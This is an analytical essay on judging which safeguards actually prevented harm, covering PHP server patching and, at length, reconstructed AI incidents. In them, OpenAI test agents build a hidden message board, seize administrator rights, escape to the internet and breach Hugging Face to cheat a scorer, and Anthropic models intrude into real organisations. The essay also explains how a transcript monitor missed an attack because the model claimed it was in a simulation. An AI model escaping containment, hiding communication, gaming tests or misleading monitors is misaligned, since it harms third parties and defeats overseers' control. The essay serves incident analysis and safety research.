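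Filters that block suspicious requests also protected unpatched servers. CrowdSec had one running three hours and 47 minutes before the official patch came out. But CrowdSec sells such filters, and most of the requests it blocked would have failed anyway, so blocked requests can't be counted as prevented break-ins.

Taking sites offline has the weakest claim to credit. A shutdown certainly protects a site while it lasts, but it deserves credit only if an attacker would otherwise have succeeded in those few days. By 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attack, even on the many sites that stayed online. The shutdowns were still reasonable at the time, because the agencies planning the response expected much worse.

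Patching deserves more credit than the first week suggests. It becomes more valuable as attackers improve, and the 24 firewalls show that a skilled group could already succeed with an exploit tailored to its target. A patched server also stays protected if a reliable exploit becomes public. But on 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a related flaw had reopened the route.

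This assessment could still be wrong for two reasons. Attackers only left themselves a way back in on 22 of the 24 firewalls, so there may be many quiet break-ins that nobody has found. Defenders may also have protected the unpatched servers by discouraging attackers. If the most valuable sites patched quickly or went offline, criminals had less reason to spend money on a reliable exploit. This is the same herd immunity argument made about the year-2000 problem, and it can't be ruled out from the published counts.

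### Planning a comparison in advance

| Case | Did protection vary? | Was there spillover? | Did anyone measure the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 | Yes, between firms and countries | Yes, through shared patches and spare programmers | Only inside organisations |
| Ozone layer | No | Complete | Yes, in the laboratory and the atmosphere |
| Surgical checklist | Yes, over time and between hospitals | Some, through staff who moved | Yes, by counting deaths and complications |
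| PHP flaws | Yes, between patched and unpatched servers | Probably, through filters and withheld exploits | Attempts yes, break-ins hardly |

Measuring the hazard is the most valuable of the three conditions, because a good enough model can replace the missing comparison group, as it did for ozone. Variation in how much was done is much less useful on its own. Preparation for the year-2000 problem varied widely, and people still argue about whether it was needed.

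Spillover can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. If attackers who meet a patched server move on to an unpatched one, the patched group has fewer break-ins and the unpatched group has more, although the total may not change. Researchers could detect this by comparing whole regions or networks with and without the safeguard, but not by comparing neighbouring servers.

For software flaws, defenders could measure the hazard with honeypots, decoy servers that exist to be attacked. SC Media UK reported that Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins on unpatched decoys, but he had deliberately set them up to favour the attacker. OffSeq ran decoys that could record attempts but could not be broken into. A better test would use several hundred decoys that copy ordinary servers, and randomly give each one the patch, a filter, both or neither. Comparing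 break-ins between the groups would show how much protection each safeguard added each week.

If none of 300 unprotected decoys were compromised in a week, the rule of three would put the weekly risk for such servers below about 1%. That estimate would hold only until someone released a better exploit, which could compromise all 300 on the same day. Skilled attackers might also avoid decoys, or ignore them because they contain nothing worth stealing, so the test would be better evidence about indiscriminate attacks than about a campaign against 240 chosen firewalls.

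## An AI incident reconstructed: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent here is a running copy of an AI model that works on a task for hours or days, issuing commands and reading the results. The agents took private code and data, so this was not a near miss. But the attack ended without any known damage to the models and datasets the public uses, and both companies said they had detected it. Their later accounts show fairly clearly who noticed what and when, but less clearly why the attack ended.

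The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI said in its August 2026 technical report that it ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure their full ability. In later replays, OpenAI found that the safeguards it uses for customers, which were not running during the test, would have flagged many of the agents' actions. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They could all download software packages from one shared service, an internal copy of Artifactory. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an internal research model, which did most of the attacking.

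### Signals before the attack

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May agents were also using Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

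On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice. One plausible reason is that agents are meant to attack software in ExploitGym, so suspicious activity could have looked like part of the test. The staff may also have felt reassured because nothing had yet gone badly wrong. That would be near-miss bias, but there is no evidence either way.

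The agents' activity continued for another week, and late on 4 July it overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline, kept its stored data as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy came online early on 6 July.

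Over those two days, OpenAI removed a credential that many tests had shared, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

### What the repairs fixed

The repairs blocked the route they were meant to close. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, as did attempts to gain administrator rights on 9 July. Agents regained those rights only on 13 July, through a different flaw. Anyone who had checked only the old route would have judged the repairs a success.

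But just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again without needing administrator rights. By that afternoon they were also exchanging messages through Artifactory, using a method the repairs had not blocked. The repairs therefore deserve credit for keeping administrator rights from agents for a week, but not for containing them.

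According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild had erased the old message board only as a side effect. The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered, although other employees had seen the board in late May and on 27 June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled these early signals.

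Erasing the messages also could not undo the model's training. The research model had been trained while the first message board was in use. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and thinks this probably made them more likely to do so during the test. Even after a perfect repair of Artifactory, the model could therefore still have been inclined to look for another channel.

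OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter blog post on 26 August, and the two differ slightly on how much the missed signals mattered. In the report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the post it wrote that they "should have".

Whether an earlier response would have prevented the attack depends on which signal OpenAI had acted on and how. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough alone, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that started after the repairs and got out by a different route. If the staff had also investigated why agents were talking to each other, OpenAI might have delayed the restart. The observation in late May was a better opportunity, because OpenAI was still training the research model, or was about to, and could have changed the training as well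 as the network.

Hindsight bias makes these signals look clearer than they were. OpenAI's timeline lists the alerts that turned out to matter, but not the others that its responders handled in the same weeks. Without knowing how many similar alerts were harmless, outsiders can't judge how unreasonable it was to let the run continue. A stronger response is easier to justify on 5 July, when responders already had evidence that agents had taken over the service.

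### The attack and its discovery

The table gives the main events, with times in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Started a message board and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Became administrators of Artifactory | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory | OpenAI found the compromise and rebuilt the service |
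| 7–8 July | Reached the internet and started new message boards | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 10 July | Found exposed credentials of Hugging Face users | |
| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 12 July | Many stopped at about 01:30; others continued | |
| 13 July | Last recorded action against Hugging Face at 14:14 | Hugging Face cut off their access |
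| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert at 12:03 led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | The two companies connected their investigations |
| 21 July | | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible |

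The fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

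In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in and then wrote, "OpenAI’s security team discovered this anomalous activity internally," but did not say when. It also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own systems. A reader could easily conclude that each company had caught the attack separately.

Other accounts gave reason to doubt this. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cited a Reuters report that nobody had identified the attacker for about a week. *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, by the security company Gridinsoft, noted that the statement gave no date for OpenAI's discovery, and that OpenAI had told Reuters the news agency's report contained "several inaccuracies" without identifying them. Gridinsoft therefore treated the delay as reported but unconfirmed.

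The August report largely confirmed the delay. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, almost six days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face. It was about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI says that activity was not part of the chain of events that led to the attack. At the time, nobody at the company had reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face.

OpenAI connected the two incidents the next day. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. The software developer Willison (2026), summarising OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI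 accidental attack*, identified this reply as the moment when OpenAI made the connection.

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face a few days earlier, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Willison puts the gap at one day, dating the contact to 16 July and OpenAI's report to 17 July. OpenAI was asking about an attack by its own agents, some of which were still active in its network.

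The sentence in the July statement is therefore defensible only if "this anomalous activity" means everything the agents did. OpenAI's security team found a later part of that activity, and needed Hugging Face's help to link it to Hugging Face. The alert deserves credit for limiting the damage inside OpenAI, where responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It also helped identify the attacker. Hugging Face might eventually have identified the attacker alone, since it had the name of OpenAI's server, but on 16 July it still did not know which model was behind the attack.

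### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the attack "largely with AI of our own". Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise, and a combination of several signals revealed the break-in. This makes a good case for AI as a safeguard, though later accounts suggest that the system was only partly successful.

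On 27 July Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline. Two companies that summarised it disagree on what went wrong with detection. The Italian IT company noze wrote in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) that several security tools produced signals, but the system did not rank them highly enough or combine them during the attack. The security company Anzenna concluded that the system had combined the signals correctly but never paged anyone.

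Hugging Face's description of its repairs fits Anzenna's reading a little better. The company said a serious alert would now page a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". The agents had first obtained data from its production systems early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday. When it disclosed the attack on Thursday, the company said it had detected it earlier that week, so its staff probably did not learn of it until Monday, or Sunday at the earliest.

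On either reading, the tools recorded signs of the attack before anyone fully used them. Hugging Face's AI probably deserves credit for revealing the attack, but not for catching it quickly. The AI also may not have been necessary, since an engineer returning to work on Monday might have noticed the same signals without it. Neither the disclosure nor the two summaries address that possibility.

AI made a clearer contribution after the attack. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis helped the company find out what the agents had reached and which credentials to replace, but that is separate from detecting the attack.

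### What ended the attack

Hugging Face has the strongest claim to have stopped the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security expert Schneier (2026), reproduces the company's summary of its timeline, which mentions a "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". Wijk and colleagues found that Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It had also asked Modal, a cloud computing company, to remove them from a customer's system they were using as a base.

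By then the attack had already shrunk a great deal. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The investigators think an outside process probably ended these runs, because so many agents stopped together and the investigators had seen no agents discussing computing budgets that would run out at the same time. They could not say what the process was, and OpenAI's list of key events has no entry for it.

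Wijk and colleagues also attribute the decline to the attack's failure to produce what the agents needed. Many agents had an impossible task and already knew how to produce the expected answer by cheating. They believed, wrongly, that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had found it. According to the investigators, they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool that program. One agent that had been assigning work to many others seemed to lose interest when its helpers found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test.

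Both companies had instead thought the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions. If the agents wanted solutions, some may have slowed down because they had succeeded, not because they had failed. The investigators' explanation is more convincing because so many agents could already produce the expected answers. But it relies on the reasoning the agents wrote down, which doesn't always show what drove their behaviour.

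Hugging Face's figures also show the decline. The company counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th, noze reports. The last figure covers only about 14 hours, so the average rate fell from about 320 actions an hour to 160 and then 80. Hugging Face reconstructed the incident from its own records and logs it recovered from the agents' outside base. Wijk and colleagues used the message board and the agents' transcripts, which came from OpenAI. Both sets of records show the same pattern, so missing data is unlikely to have created it.

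However, the remaining agents were still dangerous. In the day and a half after the others stopped, they collected credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions and downloaded some of its private source code. When Hugging Face locked them out, some wrote that they would wait for the service to recover, and one considered creating a new credential. This suggests the lockout prevented further harm, although nobody can say how much.

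*How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. If so, a partial lockout might have achieved little, and credit for ending the attack belongs to the decision to cut off all access rather than to any single repair.

These explanations are compatible. The attack may have shrunk on 12 July because of the sudden loss of agents and the disappointing results, then ended on 13 July because of the lockout. OpenAI's response began on 19 July, too late to have caused either.

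It is still unclear which cause mattered most. Without the lockout, a shrinking group of agents would probably have continued for some time. If the coordinators and their helpers had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced a much larger attack for another 37 hours before it cut off access. Their unexplained stop could have prevented more harm than anything either company did on purpose, though nobody has claimed credit for it. If it was a routine shutdown or a crash, it was luck in Pelopidas's sense, because avoiding the harm did not depend on the controls meant to prevent it. If someone at OpenAI ended the runs because they looked suspicious, it was a safeguard, but then it is strange that OpenAI left it out of its own timeline. OpenAI may have system logs that would settle the question.

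### What the outside investigators could examine

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's alerts and decisions comes from OpenAI. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not test that account, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a narrower scope:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days in total, over three visits |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI |
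| Questions | Seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why |
| Outside the scope | Whether safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how well OpenAI investigated and planned its repairs |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information, but not the general scope and terms |
| Payment | None, though OpenAI provided free use of its models for the analysis |

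These limits exclude most of the evidence about who deserves credit. The observation in late May and the alert of 19 July fall outside the period. The alert of 27 June and the repairs of early July fall within it, but none of the seven questions is about whether OpenAI handled them well. Nearly all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and their task did not include checking its claims. They discovered the sudden stop on 12 July while reconstructing what the agents had done, not because anyone had asked what ended the attack.

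OpenAI also asked for one of the seven questions, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. There is good evidence that it had, even if a sceptic might suspect OpenAI of trying to shift blame onto the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board.

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not question the research model that had led the attack. They also had too much material to read, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries. They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, even though copies of the model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. This is a possible common-cause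 failure, because a tendency that led the model to join the attack could also have affected its analysis.

Other sources can't fully make up for these limits. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, so agreement between the two companies is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. In July, noze wrote that independent forensic confirmation was still missing. The August investigation did not provide it, because the extent of the security breach was outside the investigation's scope.

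Fortune also described significant pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to share what it had learned. Schneier went further and asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Neither criticism was specifically about the terms of the METR and Redwood investigation, which appeared later. But a court could compel OpenAI to hand over records about its alerts and decisions, whereas outside researchers could see only what the company agreed to share.

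The strongest objection to the terms is that the company under investigation set the dates and helped to choose the questions. Even if every answer is accurate, readers could learn in detail what the agents did but very little about which people or safeguards failed. Wijk and colleagues listed the exclusions and noted that they had also left out several subjects from METR's earlier proposal for such investigations, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

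The investigators nevertheless think the exercise sets "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on site, but it invited them back twice to address gaps in the data, and they substantially revised their findings each time. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On the third visit they received 1,196, which OpenAI had chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. They also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

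Their positive view is reasonable for an investigation of what the agents did. Without outside access, the public would probably not know that so many agents had stopped before Hugging Face locked out the rest. But the precedent is much weaker for judging safeguards. A future investigation would need the alerts themselves (including those staff dismissed), the responders' messages from the time, and system logs showing when and why each run ended.

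## AI company records: incidents found and misuse stopped

The attack on Hugging Face is unusually well documented. For most AI incidents, the public has only what the developer chose to publish. Such records can be good evidence that something went wrong, but they are much weaker evidence of which safeguard limited the harm.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. They come from three sources:

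- METR took 18 from its own tests of what models can do. It had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review.
- It took 24 from public documents. Three were in an OpenAI blog post, and 21 were in system cards, the documents that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes about its new models.
- Companies shared the other two anonymously.

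Nearly half the catalogue therefore comes from Anthropic's system cards, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more than its competitors.

METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the top tier, an agent resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Like the ARMS scores in aviation, these tiers measure how much protection an event needed but don't identify the safeguard that provided it. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks the incidents within each tier, although it was the agent in seven of them. Any leniency towards itself could change only that ranking.

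In 25 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that "routine monitoring measures could catch all of them if applied", which doesn't mean that monitoring did catch them.

METR's method of finding cases also favours that conclusion, because someone had to notice an incident before METR could list it, and a successful cover-up would be missing. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published in October 2026, METR urges companies to protect the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

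METR first collected the incidents for a study of AI agents inside four companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, and could redact its own non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions. These terms hardly affect the incidents that were already public, but they matter more if 44 is treated as an estimate of how many incidents there have been.

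### Anthropic's intrusions during tests

Anthropic's records show how long a serious incident can go unnoticed. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

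In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

The first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth intrusion, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The count excludes a separate August case, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute, a government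 body that tests AI models, deliberately gave it internet access.

So OpenAI's disclosure led to the discovery of the first three intrusions, and preparations for an outside review led to the fourth. No safeguard running at the time raised an alarm that anyone acted on. The reasons the runs ended were mostly just as accidental:

| Model | What it did | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took over an outsider's machine after losing contact with its target | It used up its budget of text |
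| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library for Python software | The session timed out as it prepared another package |
| Internal research model | Broke into a system near its target on the network | It recognised a real company and stopped |

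Only the research model stopped because of its own judgement. In July Anthropic cited this as a reason for "cautious optimism". Anthropic then replayed the run many times from the point where the model recognised the company, and the model backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of the replays. If each further set of ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have needed about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely, and now describes the original stop as possibly lucky.

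PyPI's security systems deserve more credit, since they automatically removed the malicious package in less than an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had installed it, and Mythos 5 had used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. It is less clear how much further harm the removal prevented. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. The model had chosen the package's name to trap employees of a company that didn't exist, so ordinary programmers had little reason to install it.

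A working command for abandoning a broken task might have prevented two of the intrusions. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with such a command, the model used it every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 already had a command like this and tried it once its target became unreachable, but a configuration error stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. If the command had worked the first time, the run would have ended before the model touched anyone else's machine. This is strong evidence that the safeguard would have prevented that intrusion, though nobody would have noticed if it had.

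### Would monitors have caught them?

In July Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the intrusions. It later checked this by running three kinds of monitor over the three original incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against malicious hacking | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
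| Check on each action in Anthropic's coding tool | 66% of actions blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Later review of transcripts | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged during the attack | Incident flagged |

The filters would have stopped all three runs, since one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But the test instructions themselves triggered them, because the exercise was openly about hacking. The filters would have blocked a properly isolated test just as quickly, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests. They deserve credit for protecting against customers who want to attack someone, but they can't distinguish a safe exercise from one that has escaped its limits.

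Most worryingly, the transcript review would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, which Anthropic considers the most serious. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor, also a Claude model, to classify its actions as harmless. When Anthropic hid the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions, up from about 1%. The monitor did detect the research model's attack, but only because that model had written about the harm it caused.

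These results weaken METR's claim about routine monitoring. Mythos 5 didn't disable a monitor or erase any logs either, yet a monitor with the complete transcript would probably still have missed what it did. Anthropic says the blocking monitors it has since built catch these behaviours reliably. That is encouraging, but Anthropic built them with these incidents in mind, so the next unfamiliar failure will be a better test.

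Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their behaviour reckless, and that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs.

### Misuse that companies report stopping

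AI companies also publish threat reports about people who used their models for crime, espionage or propaganda. A company can document that it banned an account, but to show that the ban prevented harm, it would also need to know what the user did next.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a rare case with evidence of what happened after a refusal. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT and broadly followed the original plan.

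The campaign achieved little. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular image OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. ChatGPT's refusal deserves little credit for this, although a better plan might have worked better. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which is another possible explanation. The user also described running Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, so other tools were available. OpenAI later banned the user's account.

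In another case in the same report, a user linked to a Russian network generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. If so, suspending such a network's largest social media accounts would reduce its reach more than banning its ChatGPT accounts.

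OpenAI also banned a scam network, probably based in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. OpenAI says the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. But its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI couldn't verify, and scam workers may exaggerate their results to impress their supervisors. Even if the figures are accurate, they describe the harm before the ban. OpenAI doesn't report whether the scammers switched to another model.

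In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) announced bans on two groups of accounts that had posted about data centres, tariffs and technology. Most of the posts it found got little or no attention, so the bans can't have prevented much influence in the short term, though they might have stopped the groups from improving. OpenAI couldn't tell why the groups had used an American model when Chinese ones were available, so it is hard to predict what they would do without it.

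The evidence of harm is much stronger in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One actor, whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage, stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. In another breach, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

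In cases like these, Anthropic intervened after the theft, so it can only have prevented later thefts. Even that is uncertain, because attackers can find another way to access AI. One attacker spent about three weeks attacking further organisations with an AI access key stolen from a victim's software supplier, and banning the attacker's own account would not have cut off that key.

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. This is a useful measure of how dangerous AI has become, but the value of a ban depends on how much more Claude helps the attacker than their next best tool would. Anthropic points out that anyone can download software such as PentAGI, which reproduces much of the tooling for automated attacks. An attacker would still need a capable model to run it. A ban might therefore delay an amateur for months and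 barely slow a state intelligence service, but the report doesn't measure either delay.

Anthropic may be able to get better evidence by asking other companies whether a banned attacker turned up on their services, how soon, and whether the later attacks were less successful. It already shares intelligence with them where appropriate. Their answers would miss anyone who switched to a model on their own computer, but would still show whether a ban usually ends an operation or only moves it elsewhere.

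### Models held back from release

Developers can also restrict access to a whole model rather than block one user. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that could continue a text in fairly convincing prose. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. Over the following months it released larger versions, and in November it published the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

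Even at the time, there was little reason to credit the restriction for that quiet record. Two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own copy of the full-sized model in August 2019, so a determined propagandist could have used theirs for the last three months of the restriction. No large campaign that relied on GPT-2 came to light after the full release either, which suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the danger. But people may have failed to recognise some machine-written text, and the delay gave researchers time to study how to detect it.

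In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model was a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

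Epoch AI's distinction matters because the restriction could have helped in two ways. It kept attackers from using Mythos Preview to exploit flaws, which was probably a real danger. If other developers stayed on trend, attackers would have had to wait about seven months for an equally capable model. The restriction also gave defenders a head start on repairs, but this benefit is harder to credit to Mythos Preview because they might have found many of the same flaws with other tools. Measuring it would require testing older models on the same software and counting the flaws that only Mythos Preview found.

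The full restriction on models of this class was brief. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's threat report found no malicious hacking with either Fable or the Mythos models up to August, and it credits safeguards with greatly reducing the models' ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards probably helped, but Fable had been public for less than three of the nine months covered. The attackers in the report were also already succeeding with older Claude models, so they may have had little reason to switch.

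### What would improve the record

On 28 July 2026 METR proposed that independent researchers should lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the most serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions they would answer. These include which safeguards were active, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, whether training had rewarded similar behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

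Investigators can know which safeguards were active without knowing which one worked. But METR also wants them to be able to run the models involved and recreate the incident, which would let them test how much a safeguard contributed. Anthropic's replays show why this matters, since they revealed that what looked like good judgement by the research model was probably luck. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

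Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR to investigate its four intrusions. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the incident period, as well as interviews in which employees may share confidential information. As written, these terms are much better than the narrow ones OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Investigators also need companies to keep records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose what companies should put in an incident report and what they should keep in case investigators ask for it. A report would identify the exact model and the tools it could use, and include a redacted log of its activity. The company would keep the full log, with times, the model's written reasoning, the results its tools returned and the output of any filters. The framework also covers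 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm, which include near misses.

The filter outputs would be especially useful for assigning credit, because they would show which filter reacted and when. But the framework sorts the causes of failure and has no category for what prevented or limited the harm. A short additional field could record what stopped the event, how anyone found out about it, and what else might have stopped it. The entries would often be guesses, but investigators could check them while the logs still existed.

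AI companies may not keep their records for long. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August because it still had the test transcripts. If the same thing had happened on a customer's account without triggering an alarm, the record would normally have been gone by March. Keeping everything for longer would put customers' privacy at risk, so Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage mainly where agents do riskier work, such as handling money.

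The new state laws require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers of the most advanced models report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident it defines involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The fourth is closer to a near miss, because nobody has to have been hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

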